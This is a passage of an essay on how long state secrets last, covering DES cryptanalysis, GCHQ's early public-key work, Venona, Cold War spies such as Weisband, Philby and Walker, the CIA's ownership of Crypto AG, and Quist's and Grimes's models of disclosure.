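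Full DES held up far better than most of these. Biham and Shamir noticed that almost any change to its structure made it much weaker, which suggests that someone had tuned its parts against this attack rather than choosing them arbitrarily. Shortly before their book went to the publisher, Coppersmith told them that IBM had known about the attack since 1974. When they asked whether it was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known about, he refused to answer.

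### What the designers seem to have missed

IBM's team probably hadn't known about a stronger attack, linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric, inspired by Biham and Shamir, published in 1993. It looks for a set of input bits and a set of output bits whose combined values agree noticeably more often or less often than half the time. With enough messages, an attacker can use this slight bias to work out bits of the key. By Coppersmith's figures, the attack needs about a tenth as much text as the differential one. It also works with any messages whose contents the attacker knows, so he doesn't have to choose them.

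IBM partly covered this with a rule that no single output bit of an S-box could come too close to a simple combination of input bits. A better rule would have covered combinations of output bits as well, but Coppersmith wrote that "to the best of my recollection it was not part of the design criteria." DES had already shown signs of another gap in 1987, when Donald Davies described a theoretical attack that used correlations between neighbouring S-boxes. Biham and Shamir saw no sign that the designers had tried to minimise these correlations.

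So IBM's team had defended DES very well against the attack it knew, and only partly against those it apparently didn't. We can't tell from this what the NSA knew. Perhaps it had never thought of linear cryptanalysis, or had thought of it and said nothing to IBM. It might also have judged the attack too impractical to matter, which was still Coppersmith's opinion in 1994. (Matsui carried it out that year, with twelve workstations running for fifty days, but an experimenter doesn't have to collect trillions of messages from someone else's machine.)

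### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Every cipher described so far requires the sender and the recipient to share a secret beforehand. James Ellis worked at GCHQ, where distributing keys was becoming a serious expense. In *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (Ellis, 1970), he wrote that people generally regarded the need for a shared secret as "self-evident", and then questioned it. He showed that secure communication was possible in principle without one, but his scheme used huge tables and nobody could have built it.

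In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh explains the idea with padlocks. Bob hands out open padlocks and keeps the only key. Alice locks her message in a box with one of them, and only Bob can open it, so neither has to send the other a key. Ellis needed a mathematical operation that works like a padlock, easy to do but hard to undo without extra knowledge.

Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them and publishes the product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. If the primes are 5 and 7, N is 35. To send the message 2, the sender calculates 2³⁵, which is 34,359,738,368, divides it by 35 and sends the remainder, 18. The recipient uses the two primes to calculate the power that reverses this, which is 11. Dividing 18¹¹ by 35 leaves a remainder of 2, the original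 message. An eavesdropper would first have to split N into its primes. This is easy for 35, but nobody has published a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when N is hundreds of digits long.

Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, found another method and described it in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). GCHQ used neither method. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says that the agency seriously considered his method but concluded, "quite correctly at the time", that it was too expensive.

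Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography in 1976 without knowing of GCHQ's work. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman soon published RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ still kept its own work secret. When Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him only that "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*.

On 16 December 1997 GCHQ began publishing six papers from the years 1970 to 1987. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* cautiously noted that, "if authentic and complete", they showed a remarkable parallel to the academic work. Some suspicion was reasonable, since GCHQ was using papers from its own files to prove that it came first. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, reported that experts believed the claim, and the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* also accepts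 it.

A contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange points to a December 1977 paper by Ellis, which the NSA released under freedom-of-information law. In it, Ellis wrote that "non-secret encryption", GCHQ's name for public-key cryptography, had reached the stage of possible applications. The paper fits GCHQ's account but doesn't prove who was first, because it was written after the first public papers.

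### When the advantage ended

| | Insiders had it | Outsiders published it | Insiders admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1990 | 1992–1994 |
| The idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 1997 |
| Working public-key methods | 1973–1974 | 1976–1978 | 1997 |

The dates in the last column matter least. GCHQ kept silent for 27 years after Ellis's first paper, but academic cryptographers found the idea about six years after GCHQ did, and the working methods two to five years after. From then on, GCHQ was only hiding the fact that it had been first. Ellis explains the attitude behind this silence in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, writing that most scientists want to publish first, while cryptography is most valuable when potential adversaries know as little as possible. But it's hard to see what adversaries could still have learned from his papers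 by the 1980s.

The exclusive advantage was even smaller. For a few years, only GCHQ and whoever it had told could have used public-key cryptography, but GCHQ couldn't afford to.

Differential cryptanalysis probably gave the NSA an advantage, because it could help to break ciphers whose designers didn't know about it. How much it helped is unclear. The attack normally needs messages that the attacker has chosen, which an agency intercepting foreign traffic rarely has, although Biham and Shamir say that it often works with known messages instead. No public account names a foreign cipher that the NSA broke this way. The advantage ended by 1990, when any government could read about the method and repair its ciphers, so Coppersmith's later admission did not affect it.

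With stealth aircraft, the exclusive advantage could last long after the secret was lost, but here the two ended almost together. DES still remained well protected against the attack after it became public, so its designers had needed secrecy only to keep other people's ciphers weak.

### What other governments knew

It is unclear whether any state tried to steal these methods or found them itself. Coppersmith mentions no attempt at theft, but an IBM mathematician wouldn't necessarily have heard of one. His claim that disclosure would have weakened the American lead reflects what Americans believed about other countries. We have captured German inquiries for Ultra and at least one Soviet article for Corona. The IBM and GCHQ accounts include no comparable evidence from rival states, so neither case passes the test for a secret that survived those states.

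We can't tell from the absence of foreign publications whether another government discovered differential cryptanalysis, because one that did would presumably have kept it quiet, as the NSA did. It is much easier to tell what academics have discovered, because they build careers by publishing and we usually find out within a year or two.

One could instead examine the ciphers that a government designed before 1990. If such a cipher was easy to break with differential cryptanalysis, its designers probably didn't know the method. By this standard, FEAL's designers probably didn't know it in 1987. But they worked for NTT, a telephone company, and Japanese intelligence may have known more than they did.

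Foreign codebreakers could learn from DES itself, because its tables were published. A government that already knew about differential cryptanalysis could have tested the attack on the tables, found that they resisted it suspiciously well, and concluded that the Americans knew about it too. The secrecy about the design hid very little from such a government. One that didn't know the attack could still have noticed strange regularities in the tables and wondered what they were for. Hellman and six colleagues did this in 1976. They recovered several of IBM's design rules but didn't discover the attack that explained them, which took outside researchers another dozen years.

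### More people looking

Levy describes differential cryptanalysis as a technique "just waiting to be rediscovered". If he is right about IBM, IBM's own team was the first to rediscover it. IBM's safes could not stop outsiders from rediscovering it too. Similarly, an AI company's vetting cannot stop a rival from training an equally capable model by itself.

How long such a secret lasts depends heavily on how many capable people are working on the problem. If each outside group has a 1 percent chance per year of finding the method, the secret has an 85 percent chance of lasting 16 years with one group working on it, but only a 4 percent chance with twenty. Real groups learn from one another, as Matsui did from Biham and Shamir, so the risk is probably higher than this once a field is active.

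In the early 1970s there were few cryptographers outside governments. NIST credits DES with changing that, and quotes Bruce Schneier's explanation: "Now there was an algorithm to study." The NSA seems to have understood the danger of publishing its own work, since it had declined to submit one of its ciphers for the standard. But it helped make a very good cipher public and withheld the reasons for its design, so a generation of researchers could practise on the cipher and try to work out why it was designed that way.

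## Secrets thought safe that had already been lost

GCHQ learned from published papers that outsiders had discovered public-key cryptography. A state usually gets no such notice when a rival uncovers one of its secrets, and it may go on guarding the secret for years, as Germany did with Enigma. Every codebreaking success that lasts for years is another such case.

The United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly stole secrets from each other that the other side still thought were safe. In the case of Venona, the American effort to decrypt Soviet telegrams, each had penetrated the other without being detected.

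### Pads used twice

In February 1943 Carter Clarke of US Army intelligence ordered the codebreakers at Arlington Hall, Virginia, to look at Soviet diplomatic telegrams. Haynes and Klehr write in *Venona* (2017) that he hoped to learn whether Stalin was seriously pursuing a separate peace. The government had been collecting copies of international cables since 1939. Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher until a few weeks earlier, began work on the Soviet telegrams.

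The Soviets enciphered each telegram in two steps. A clerk looked up each word or phrase in a codebook, which gave a number for it. He then added random digits from a one-time pad, a set of pages of which only the sender and the receiver had copies. He added each column separately and carried nothing. If the code group was 4182 and the next group on the pad was 7359 (both invented here), he sent

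4182 + 7359 = 1431.

An eavesdropper who intercepts 1431 can't work back to 4182, however good his computers are. For any code group he guesses, exactly one pad group would have turned it into 1431, and all 10,000 pad groups were equally likely, so intercepting the digits doesn't make any guess more or less likely.

This holds only if nobody uses the page again. Suppose another clerk enciphers 2605 with the same pad group and sends 9954. The eavesdropper can subtract one intercepted group from the other, again column by column:

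1431 − 9954 = 2587 = 4182 − 2605.

The pad has cancelled out, so the codebreaker can guess that one message contains a very common code group and check whether the difference between the two enciphered messages then gives another common group in the second. With enough overlapping text, he can strip the pad from both.

A codebreaker first has to find out which pad pages were used twice. Two messages on different pages will have the same enciphered group in the same position about once in 10,000 groups. If ten common code groups each make up 2 percent of the text, two messages on the same page will match at least forty times as often. *Venona* (Hatch, 2022) describes how analysts found statistical anomalies that a true one-time pad would not produce. Hatch thinks the Soviets probably duplicated pages under the pressure of the German advance on Moscow. They distributed the copies so cleverly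 that no clerk who used them could have noticed.

Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, found the first weakness in Soviet trade telegrams in October 1943. A break into the cipher used by the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, followed in late 1944. Even then the analysts had only columns of code groups, and they had never seen the codebook. Meredith Gardner, a language teacher, worked out its meanings from context and began to read parts of messages in the summer of 1946. (The Americans had in fact brought a photocopy of an older, half-burned Soviet codebook out of Germany in 1945. They did not realise that it fitted some of the messages until 1953.)

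### What the telegrams gave away

The Americans could read only text that had been enciphered with duplicated pages. According to NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), they could read 49 percent of the telegrams that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, 15 percent of those from 1943 and 1.8 percent of those from 1942 (23 of nearly 1,300). Many translations have gaps marked "unrecoverable", where the page had no duplicate. The project produced about 3,000 translations, and the analysts never read a message as it was being sent.

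The telegrams referred to agents by covernames, and the FBI had to find the people behind them. In June 1950 Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who worked with Gardner, listed 64 covernames that he had positively or tentatively identified and 206 that he had not. Some of the 64 belonged to Soviet officials or to public figures whom nobody suspected, but 34 belonged to Americans apparently working for the KGB. The KGB had sometimes made identification easy by choosing a covername that hinted at the agent's real name. It gave Boris Moros the covername FROST, which is *moroz* in Russian.

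The telegrams led investigators to the atomic spies Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg, and to the British diplomat Donald Maclean. By the middle of 1952, Lamphere's reports and the telegrams accounted for about 65 Americans working for the KGB. A covername in a telegram isn't proof of spying, though, because KGB officers sometimes reported on people who didn't know they were talking to the KGB. A once-secret history of the project by NSA (1995) opens with a warning that some of the people named had never been disloyal and that others might have been helping American or allied intelligence.

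### The linguist who wandered around

The KGB heard about the project before Arlington Hall had read any KGB messages. Elizabeth Bentley, a courier who went to the FBI in 1945, said the KGB had picked up some limited information about it in 1944. The KGB soon had a much better source.

William Weisband, a Russian speaker at Arlington Hall, claimed to have been born in Egypt, though Gonzalez (2020) thinks Odessa is more likely. The KGB had recruited him in 1934, according to Hatch and Benson's *The SIGINT Background* (2000). He arrived without the usual security check, and a colonel who liked him vouched for him instead. Gene Grabeel remembered that "he just wandered around" and did nothing. But he was a fine linguist, and helping colleagues with their Russian gave him a reason to look at almost anything. He also asked the section's secretary to show him any interesting papers that crossed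 her desk.

On 20 December 1946 Gardner decoded a telegram that listed leading scientists on the atomic bomb project. He recalled Weisband looking over his shoulder as he filled in the worksheet. Nobody kept a close check on documents, so Weisband could easily have taken papers home in the evening, photographed them and brought them back in the morning.

By then Arlington Hall was also reading current messages of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry. Over a period of months in 1948, the Soviet systems changed until it could no longer read any of them. The codebreakers called this loss "Black Friday", and Hatch and Benson call it "perhaps the most significant intelligence loss in U.S. history".

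American officials disagreed about the cause. In August 1948 the Soviets had ordered the greatest possible use of landlines for enciphered messages. A US Navy study that October found no clear evidence of a leak and concluded that the changes were reasonable security measures. The German navy had explained away its suspicious cases in 1941 in much the same way. But Clarke thought the losses were too disastrous to be a coincidence and suspected a spy for two years, according to topsecretumbra's *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History*. In late 1948, Arlington Hall began to restrict access to information within the Russian section.

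Spartacus Educational's *William Weisband* quotes a February 1948 Soviet memorandum that supports Clarke. According to the memorandum, Weisband had supplied very valuable documents on American codebreaking for a year, and the defensive measures taken in response had already reduced the Americans' success. This evidence comes from the adversary's own files, but through a secondary source. It also leaves some doubt about when the loss began, since it implies early 1947, while NSA's public account says the KGB reactivated Weisband in early 1945.

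Moscow may also have been slow to correct the original mistake. The Venona telegrams between Canberra and Moscow run from 1943 to 1948, according to coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*, so at least one Soviet mission apparently kept sending breakable messages long after the KGB had reached Weisband. Perhaps he reported that the Americans were making progress without explaining how. Replacing pads all over the world would also have taken time.

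The telegrams eventually exposed Weisband indirectly. In 1949 the FBI identified the covername NIK as Amadeo Sabatini, who told them about an aircraft worker named Jones York. In April 1950 York described a KGB contact called Bill, who had introduced himself in 1941 with half of a torn photograph of Shirley Temple. York then picked Weisband out of a crowd in Los Angeles. An Army background investigation had found nothing against Weisband only weeks or months earlier.

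Weisband admitted nothing. He served a year in prison for contempt of a grand jury but was never tried for espionage. Oliver Kirby, who had run the Russian section, said the codebreaking agency wanted to move past the case with as little publicity as possible. The agency was so secretive about the case that as late as 1960, NSA's own security office didn't know most of what York had told the FBI ten years earlier.

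Weisband may appear in the telegrams himself. A telegram sent from New York to Moscow in June 1943 described an agent called ZVENO, or "link", who had taken an Italian course at a place ending in "-INGTON, VIRGINIA" and would soon leave for Britain. His password began "Hullo, Bill." Analysts issued the best translation in 1979, but nobody connected it with Weisband until the early 1990s. NSA's secret history rated the match only as possible because none of the details was unique to him. The agency's later public account states the match as fact but gives no new evidence.

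### Philby reads about his friends

Kim Philby arrived in Washington in October 1949 to represent MI6, the British secret intelligence service. He was also a Soviet agent. His official reading included Venona translations, which he received regularly from April 1950 to at least June 1951. He met Gardner a few times, and Gardner noticed that he had nothing to say in return.

The translations contained clues to a source who had given the KGB the texts of British telegrams in Washington. The KGB headed these texts "Material G". Gardner considered whether G was a category of information or stood for the ambassador, Lord Halifax, since Russian often uses G for H. G stood for GOMER, the Russian form of Homer, which was Donald Maclean's covername. Philby could follow the search as it narrowed. In late May 1951, after Philby had sent a warning, Maclean fled with Guy Burgess, another Soviet agent.

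Philby also had reason to worry about himself. The British had intercepted some KGB traffic between London and Moscow from September 1945, just after a Soviet cipher clerk defected in Canada. In one message, Moscow confirmed what Philby, under the covername STANLEY, had reported about the defection. His colleagues in London recalled him in June 1951, and analysts seem to have first recovered his covername that September.

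Philby and Weisband could tell Moscow which messages were in danger. Weisband's warning helped end the reading of current Soviet traffic, because the Soviets could change their ciphers. But the wartime telegrams were already in American files, and analysts went on breaking them until 1980. The KGB could warn Maclean, but it couldn't remove the evidence against him. An adversary who learns of a codebreaking success can protect its future messages, but not those already intercepted.

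The public heard about the project much later, in July 1995, when CIA director John Deutch released the first translations at a ceremony described in *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996). By then Moscow had known of the project for at least 47 years. It had also known before most of the CIA. A few people there had seen Gardner's early reports, but the agency did not officially join the work until 1952. The secrecy had some purpose, since the FBI and CIA were still following leads and publishing a covername might have alerted an agent they hadn't found. It also meant that for decades the KGB knew more about the evidence against Americans accused of spying than those Americans or their lawyers did.

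### Ultra and Moscow

Britain lost Ultra to the Soviet Union in a similar way. From 1941 it gave Stalin some of the intelligence from decrypted German messages but hid the source, partly because it feared that the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park for about a year from the summer of 1942, exposed the source by smuggling out decrypts and handing them to a KGB officer in London. They included material on German preparations for the offensive at Kursk in July 1943. Historians disagree about how much this helped, since the Red Army had its own scouts and agents and was expecting an attack there.

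According to KGB records, he supplied 5,832 documents between 1941 and 1945, though many came from his other government jobs. His London contact was Anatoly Gorsky, who took over the KGB's Washington office in 1944 and appears in the Venona telegrams as VADIM.

Britain kept the Ultra secret from Germany but lost it to the Soviet Union while those two countries were at war with each other. Moscow had every reason not to tell the Germans, but one careless message in a weak Soviet cipher might have revealed the secret to Berlin. The British rules could protect Ultra from exposure through captured officers and suspicious attacks in North Africa, but not through a Soviet radio operator, because nobody in London knew the Soviets had the secret.

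British investigators got their first clue when they searched Burgess's flat in 1951 and found unsigned notes on confidential government conversations. John Colville, Churchill's former secretary, helped identify Cairncross as their author. Cairncross admitted very little and resigned. He confessed to spying in 1964, but the public did not hear of it until 1979. By then Winterbotham's book had been out for five years, and its readers had believed Ultra had been kept secret from everyone.

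### Key lists for sale

John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, handled messages at the headquarters of the Atlantic submarine force in Norfolk, Virginia. In late 1967, short of money, he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with the key list for a navy cipher machine and asked for a regular salary. He kept selling secrets until 1985.

The machines were good, and there is no public evidence that Soviet mathematicians ever broke them. As with Enigma, their security depended on the daily key, which the navy printed in advance on lists. Someone with both the machine and the list could read the messages without breaking the cipher. Walker photographed the lists and technical manuals with a miniature camera. The KGB gave him a small device for tracing the wiring inside the rotors.

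On 23 January 1968, within months of Walker's first visit to the Soviet embassy, North Korea seized the American intelligence ship USS *Pueblo*. The crew could not destroy everything in time, and the North Koreans captured several cipher machines and their manuals. American officials could take some comfort in knowing that the keys on board would soon expire, but they didn't know that Walker was selling new ones. If the Soviets got access to the machines, as most writers on the case believe, each loss made the other far worse.

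Soviet diplomatic records suggest that the seizure took Moscow by surprise, and North Korea had its own reasons for the attack. The timing has nonetheless led some people to suspect that Moscow arranged it to get machines that matched Walker's lists.

Walker reportedly forged the record of a background check to avoid facing a real one and keep his access. Before he retired from the navy in 1976, he recruited a friend, Jerry Whitworth, who handled cipher material in the Pacific. Later he brought in his brother Arthur and his son Michael, a sailor on the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*.

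His former wife Barbara had known for most of that time. She finally told the FBI in November 1984, not knowing that their son Michael was involved. She had been drinking, and the agent who interviewed her filed the report without recommending any action. Other agents took it up months later. Earlier in 1984, Whitworth had written anonymously to the FBI, hinting at a large espionage ring and asking for immunity, but then lost his nerve. In May 1985 agents followed Walker to a roadside in Maryland, where he left a bag of Michael's documents for a Soviet contact. They arrested him that night.

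William Studeman, the director of naval intelligence, told the court that sentenced Whitworth that the losses could have decided a war in the Soviet Union's favour. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, said his service regarded the ring as the greatest success in its history and had used it to read more than a million messages. Both statements need some caution, because Studeman was writing to support a heavy sentence, and Yurchenko hadn't worked on the case himself and went back to Moscow after three months. But their basic judgment is hard to dispute, because an enemy with current keys could have found out where American ships and submarines were going. This would have mattered most in a war between the two countries, which never happened.

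### The company that belonged to the CIA

For decades, many governments that couldn't design their own cipher machines bought them from Crypto AG in Switzerland. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, reached an understanding with American codebreakers in the 1950s about which countries should get his best machines. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein.

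They could then sell machines that worked properly but were easier to break than they looked. Suppose a machine appears to have 2⁸⁰ possible keys, but someone who knows a flaw in its design needs to try only 2⁴⁰. The customer's experts would calculate that an attacker trying a million keys a second needed about 38 billion years, while someone who knew the flaw would need less than two weeks. (These figures are invented, and the real machines varied.) Most of the company's employees knew nothing about the arrangement. One engineer who improved Syria's machines without permission lost his job.

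More than 120 governments bought machines from Crypto, including Iran, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. The Americans read Egyptian messages during the Camp David talks in 1978 and helped Britain read Argentine ones during the Falklands War in 1982. The Soviet Union and China, whose messages the Americans most wanted to read, never bought the machines.

The customers had several warnings. James Bamford's 1982 book on the NSA described a secret agreement with Hagelin. After a bombing in West Berlin in 1986, President Reagan announced in detail what Libyan diplomats had told Tripoli, a disclosure that the regulations for Ultra would have forbidden. Iran, which used similar machines, took notice. In 1992 it arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months until the company paid about a million dollars for his release. Bühler had known nothing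 about the agreement, but he took his questions to journalists when he came home. *The Baltimore Sun* published a long investigation in 1995.

Argentina, Egypt, Italy and several other countries then cancelled or suspended their orders. Iran soon started buying again.

It's unclear why so many customers stayed with Crypto. The company denied everything, and nobody outside could prove otherwise. After the Falklands War it had sent a mathematician to Buenos Aires, who told the Argentines that the Americans had probably broken an old speech scrambler but that the main machines were safe. Replacing a whole diplomatic service's equipment is expensive, and an intelligence service might have secretly owned the next supplier too. The officials who had chosen Crypto would also have had to admit that their government had spent years paying for machines that let others read its messages.

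The Germans left in 1993 because they thought the risk of exposure had become too great, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. In February 2020, *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF published the story, based on an internal CIA history they had obtained. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the operation since 1993.

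### How long the owners took to notice

The years in the table are inexact because an owner often suspects a loss long before it can prove one, as Clarke did in 1948 and Argentina did in 1982. For Crypto, the table gives the year conclusive evidence became public. No routine security check revealed the loss in any of these cases.

| What the owner lost | Loss began | Owner found out | Years | What revealed it |
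|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet wartime telegrams (Venona) | 1946 | by early 1948 | up to 2 | an agent, Weisband |
| American success against Soviet ciphers (Weisband) | 1945–1947 | 1950 | 3–5 | a decrypt, which led to York |
| Venona translations (Philby) | 1949 | suspected 1951, confirmed 1963 | 2–14 | Maclean's flight, then a confession |
| Ultra, to the Soviet Union (Cairncross) | 1942 | suspected 1951, confirmed 1964 | 9–22 | papers in Burgess's flat, then a confession |
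| US Navy keys (Walker) | 1967 | 1984–1985 | 17–18 | his former wife |
| Messages of Crypto AG's customers | 1970 or earlier | 2020 | 50 or more | an internal CIA history |

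## How much a list of successes can prove

A list of secrets that survived espionage may well include some that were stolen without their owners' knowledge, because owners have taken anywhere from two to fifty years to discover such losses. In 1980, an American admiral might have named the keys to the navy's cipher machines as a well-kept secret, although John Walker had been selling them to the Soviet Union for about twelve years.

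A list of secrets that survived espionage shows that secrets can survive it. But any secrets on the list that were stolen without anyone noticing make secrecy look more reliable than it is. The list also leaves out secrets that their owners are still keeping, which makes secrecy look less reliable.

### Losses that nobody has found

Suppose, using invented figures, that adversaries have stolen 50 of 100 secrets and that 60 percent of thefts eventually become known. Then 30 losses are known and 20 are hidden, so 70 secrets appear safe, but adversaries have 20 of them. The chance that a secret picked at random from those 70 has been stolen is 20 in 70, or about 29 percent.

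If the adversaries opened their archives and the share of penetrations that become known rose to 90 percent, only 5 of the 55 secrets that still appeared safe would be hidden losses. The chance that a secret that appeared safe had in fact been lost would fall to about 9 percent.

The answer also depends on the starting guess of how many secrets were penetrated. A pessimist might guess that adversaries had penetrated 90 of the 100. If 60 percent of those penetrations were known, the other 36 would be hidden among 46 apparent successes, so any given apparent success would have a 78 percent chance of having been penetrated.

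The possibility of hidden losses only slightly weakens the claim that secrets can survive. If three apparent successes each have a 29 percent chance of hiding a loss, and those chances are independent, all three hide a loss only about 2 percent of the time. The pessimist puts the chance that all three hide a loss at 48 percent, so he can reasonably remain unconvinced. But the chances may not be independent, because a single closed archive in Moscow could hold the evidence of several losses.

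A careless spy is also more likely to get caught than a good one, and an adversary has the most reason to protect its best sources, as Britain did with Ultra. Undiscovered losses may therefore be worse than the known ones, as the 1956 committee on leaks suspected.

### What German and Soviet records can settle

Germany's defeat made it unusually easy to check whether Ultra had stayed secret from Germany. The Allies captured German papers and could interrogate the officers who had written them. The navy's records survived largely intact, although the Luftwaffe destroyed most of its own. The Germans also kept sending important orders in Enigma, which they probably would not have done if they had known about Ultra. For Ultra and Germany, a detection rate of 90 percent seems, if anything, too low.

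Nobody captured the Soviet files in this way. The KGB's foreign intelligence files passed to its Russian successor, and most are still closed to researchers, as are those of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. But in the 1990s Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, was allowed to take notes from older files for a book, and Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, brought Britain notes he had copied in secret. Vassiliev's notes cover the years up to the early 1950s, so they help with Venona and the atomic spies but not with Corona or stealth aircraft.

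Any evidence that Soviet spies stole the secrets of Corona's camera or the F-117's coating would be in the later KGB and GRU files, and in the papers of the Soviet engineers who received what the spies collected. Until someone can read them, the absence of known losses is much weaker evidence that these two secrets were kept than it is for Ultra.

### Secrets that nobody has told

Critics of secrecy often point out how many secrets have come out, but we can't work out what fraction of all secrets that is. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) cites the philosopher David Coady's reply that nobody can give an example of a secret that is still secret, however many there are.

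The invented figures show how far this could mislead a historian. He knows about the 30 exposed losses, plus any of the other 70 secrets that their owners have released. If they have released all 70, he sees 30 losses in 100 cases, when the true number is 50. If they have released only 10, he sees 30 losses in 40 cases and concludes that adversaries get three secrets out of four. He gets the right answer only if the owners happen to have released 30.

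Hathaway (2021) reports in *Secrecy's End* that about 4.2 million people held American security clearances in 2019, and that officials create tens of millions of new classified documents. It isn't obvious how many of these contain a secret worth stealing. Hathaway also cites a congressman's remark that, by various estimates, 50 to 90 percent of classified material isn't properly labelled. A document that no adversary wants will easily stay secret, so counting it as a success would make secrecy look more effective than it is.

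### Quist's formula

Without a count of secrets, one can try to estimate a secret's life from the number of people who know it. Quist did this in *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix to his manual on classification. He multiplied seven terms to get the probability that a secret reaches an adversary:

P = k × N × C × R × M × U × A

| Term | Meaning | Quist's rough values |
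|---|---|---|
| k | chance that one person who knows the secret gives it away | 1 in 100,000 by spying; 1 in 10,000 in a careless document for outsiders; 1 in 1,000 in a careless remark to them; 1 in 100 in conversation with colleagues |
| N | number of people who know it | counted for each project |
| C | communications per person per year | counted for each project |
| R | chance that a reviewer misses the secret before release | 1 without any review; as low as 1 in 100,000 after two reviews of a document |
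| M | copies of each communication | counted for each project |
| U | chance that an unauthorised person receives it | 1 if it was meant for an outsider; 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 if it was overheard |
| A | chance that this person passes it to an adversary | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 |

A spy needs only one communication and doesn't submit it for review, so every term after N is 1. If 1,000 people know the secret, the probability of deliberate betrayal is 1 percent. But Quist doesn't say whether this is per year or over a whole career, which matters because the formula is meant to help decide how long a secret will last. The formula also leaves out independent discovery.

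He based the 1 in 100,000 on publicly reported cases of espionage, so it leaves out spies who were never caught. If 60 percent of spies get caught, the true rate is two thirds higher. Losses from large projects may be especially likely to stay hidden. Quist cites an official who said that when the Justice Department is asked to look into a leak, it often starts by asking how many people had access. If several hundred did, it probably won't investigate.

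The risk from overheard conversation rises with roughly the square of the number of people, because any two colleagues could meet and talk. N people form N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 people and 499,500 for 1,000. Suppose each pair talks in a public place once a year, a secret slips out in 1 conversation in 100, a stranger overhears 1 slip in 100, and 1 in 100 of those strangers works for the adversary. The risk is then about 0.5 percent a year for 100 people. For 1,000 people it is 50 percent, far more than the risk from spies. Splitting the 1,000 into ten isolated groups of 100 cuts it to about 5 percent.

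Quist knew that the square law couldn't hold for very large projects, since nobody on a project of 10,000 people chats with all the others. He suggested capping N at about 100. The result also depends heavily on the adversary's effort. The figure of 1 stranger in 100 assumes that the adversary sends agents to the bars where the staff drink. If the strangers are random, Quist's figure is 1 in 100,000, and overheard conversation hardly matters.

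He warned that his constants might be wrong by a factor of ten. Three of them go into the calculation for overheard talk, so the result could be off by a factor of a thousand. The formula is therefore useful for comparing precautions, but not for predicting when a secret will get out.

### Grimes and the staff of Bletchley Park

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used time explicitly. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have needed too many people to stay secret. In his model, the probability that a secret has come out after t years is

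L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

N is again the number of people involved, and p is each person's chance of exposing the secret in a given year. Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, misleading forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. He assumed that each scandal had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out.

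| Scandal | People involved | Years until exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 per million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 per million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 per million |

Bletchley Park had very roughly 10,000 staff at its wartime peak. If all of them could have exposed Ultra, the chance of exposure within five years is 18 percent at the lowest rate and 99 percent at the highest. Even the lowest rate gives a 74 percent chance over the roughly 34 years to 1974. Ultra's survival through the war would have been very unlikely at the highest rate, which is some evidence that the FBI figure is much too high for people who had sworn an oath in wartime. But Ultra is on the list because it survived, so it would be a mistake to estimate a typical leak rate from it.

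Grimes's sample has the opposite problem, because it consists entirely of secrets that came out. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares it to judging toupees by the ones you notice, which are always the bad ones. Grimes acknowledged the possible bias but thought the true rate was probably higher than his estimate, since even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. But the Watergate example has the same bias, since we know about that conspiracy because it failed.

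Hagen also objects that the three cases have little in common, and that the Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals. He adds that Grimes used the total staff of whole institutions, when far fewer people were in a position to know. Grimes did this deliberately to get a low value of p. The same objection applies to Bletchley, where many people saw only their own small part of the work. If just 1,000 of them knew enough to expose Ultra, the lowest rate gives a 2 percent chance over five years and the highest gives 66 percent. (The rates themselves would be higher if Grimes had counted only those in the know, so it's a bit unfair to correct one number and not the other.)

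Grimes's paper also contained a mathematical error. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), a reader's comment on the journal's website, pointed out that when the number of conspirators changed, some of his curves showed the probability of exposure falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes published a *Correction* (2016), which left the results for a constant number of conspirators unchanged. Another reader complained that nobody could get a general leak rate from three cases when one case's rate was over 50 times the others. The editor who had handled the paper replied that three estimates were better than none.

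The corrected model still gives a secret known to a billion people an implausible 37 percent chance of lasting a year, because φ can't exceed 1. Grimes kept φ when he restated the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). This limit on φ makes little difference at Bletchley's size with the lowest rate.

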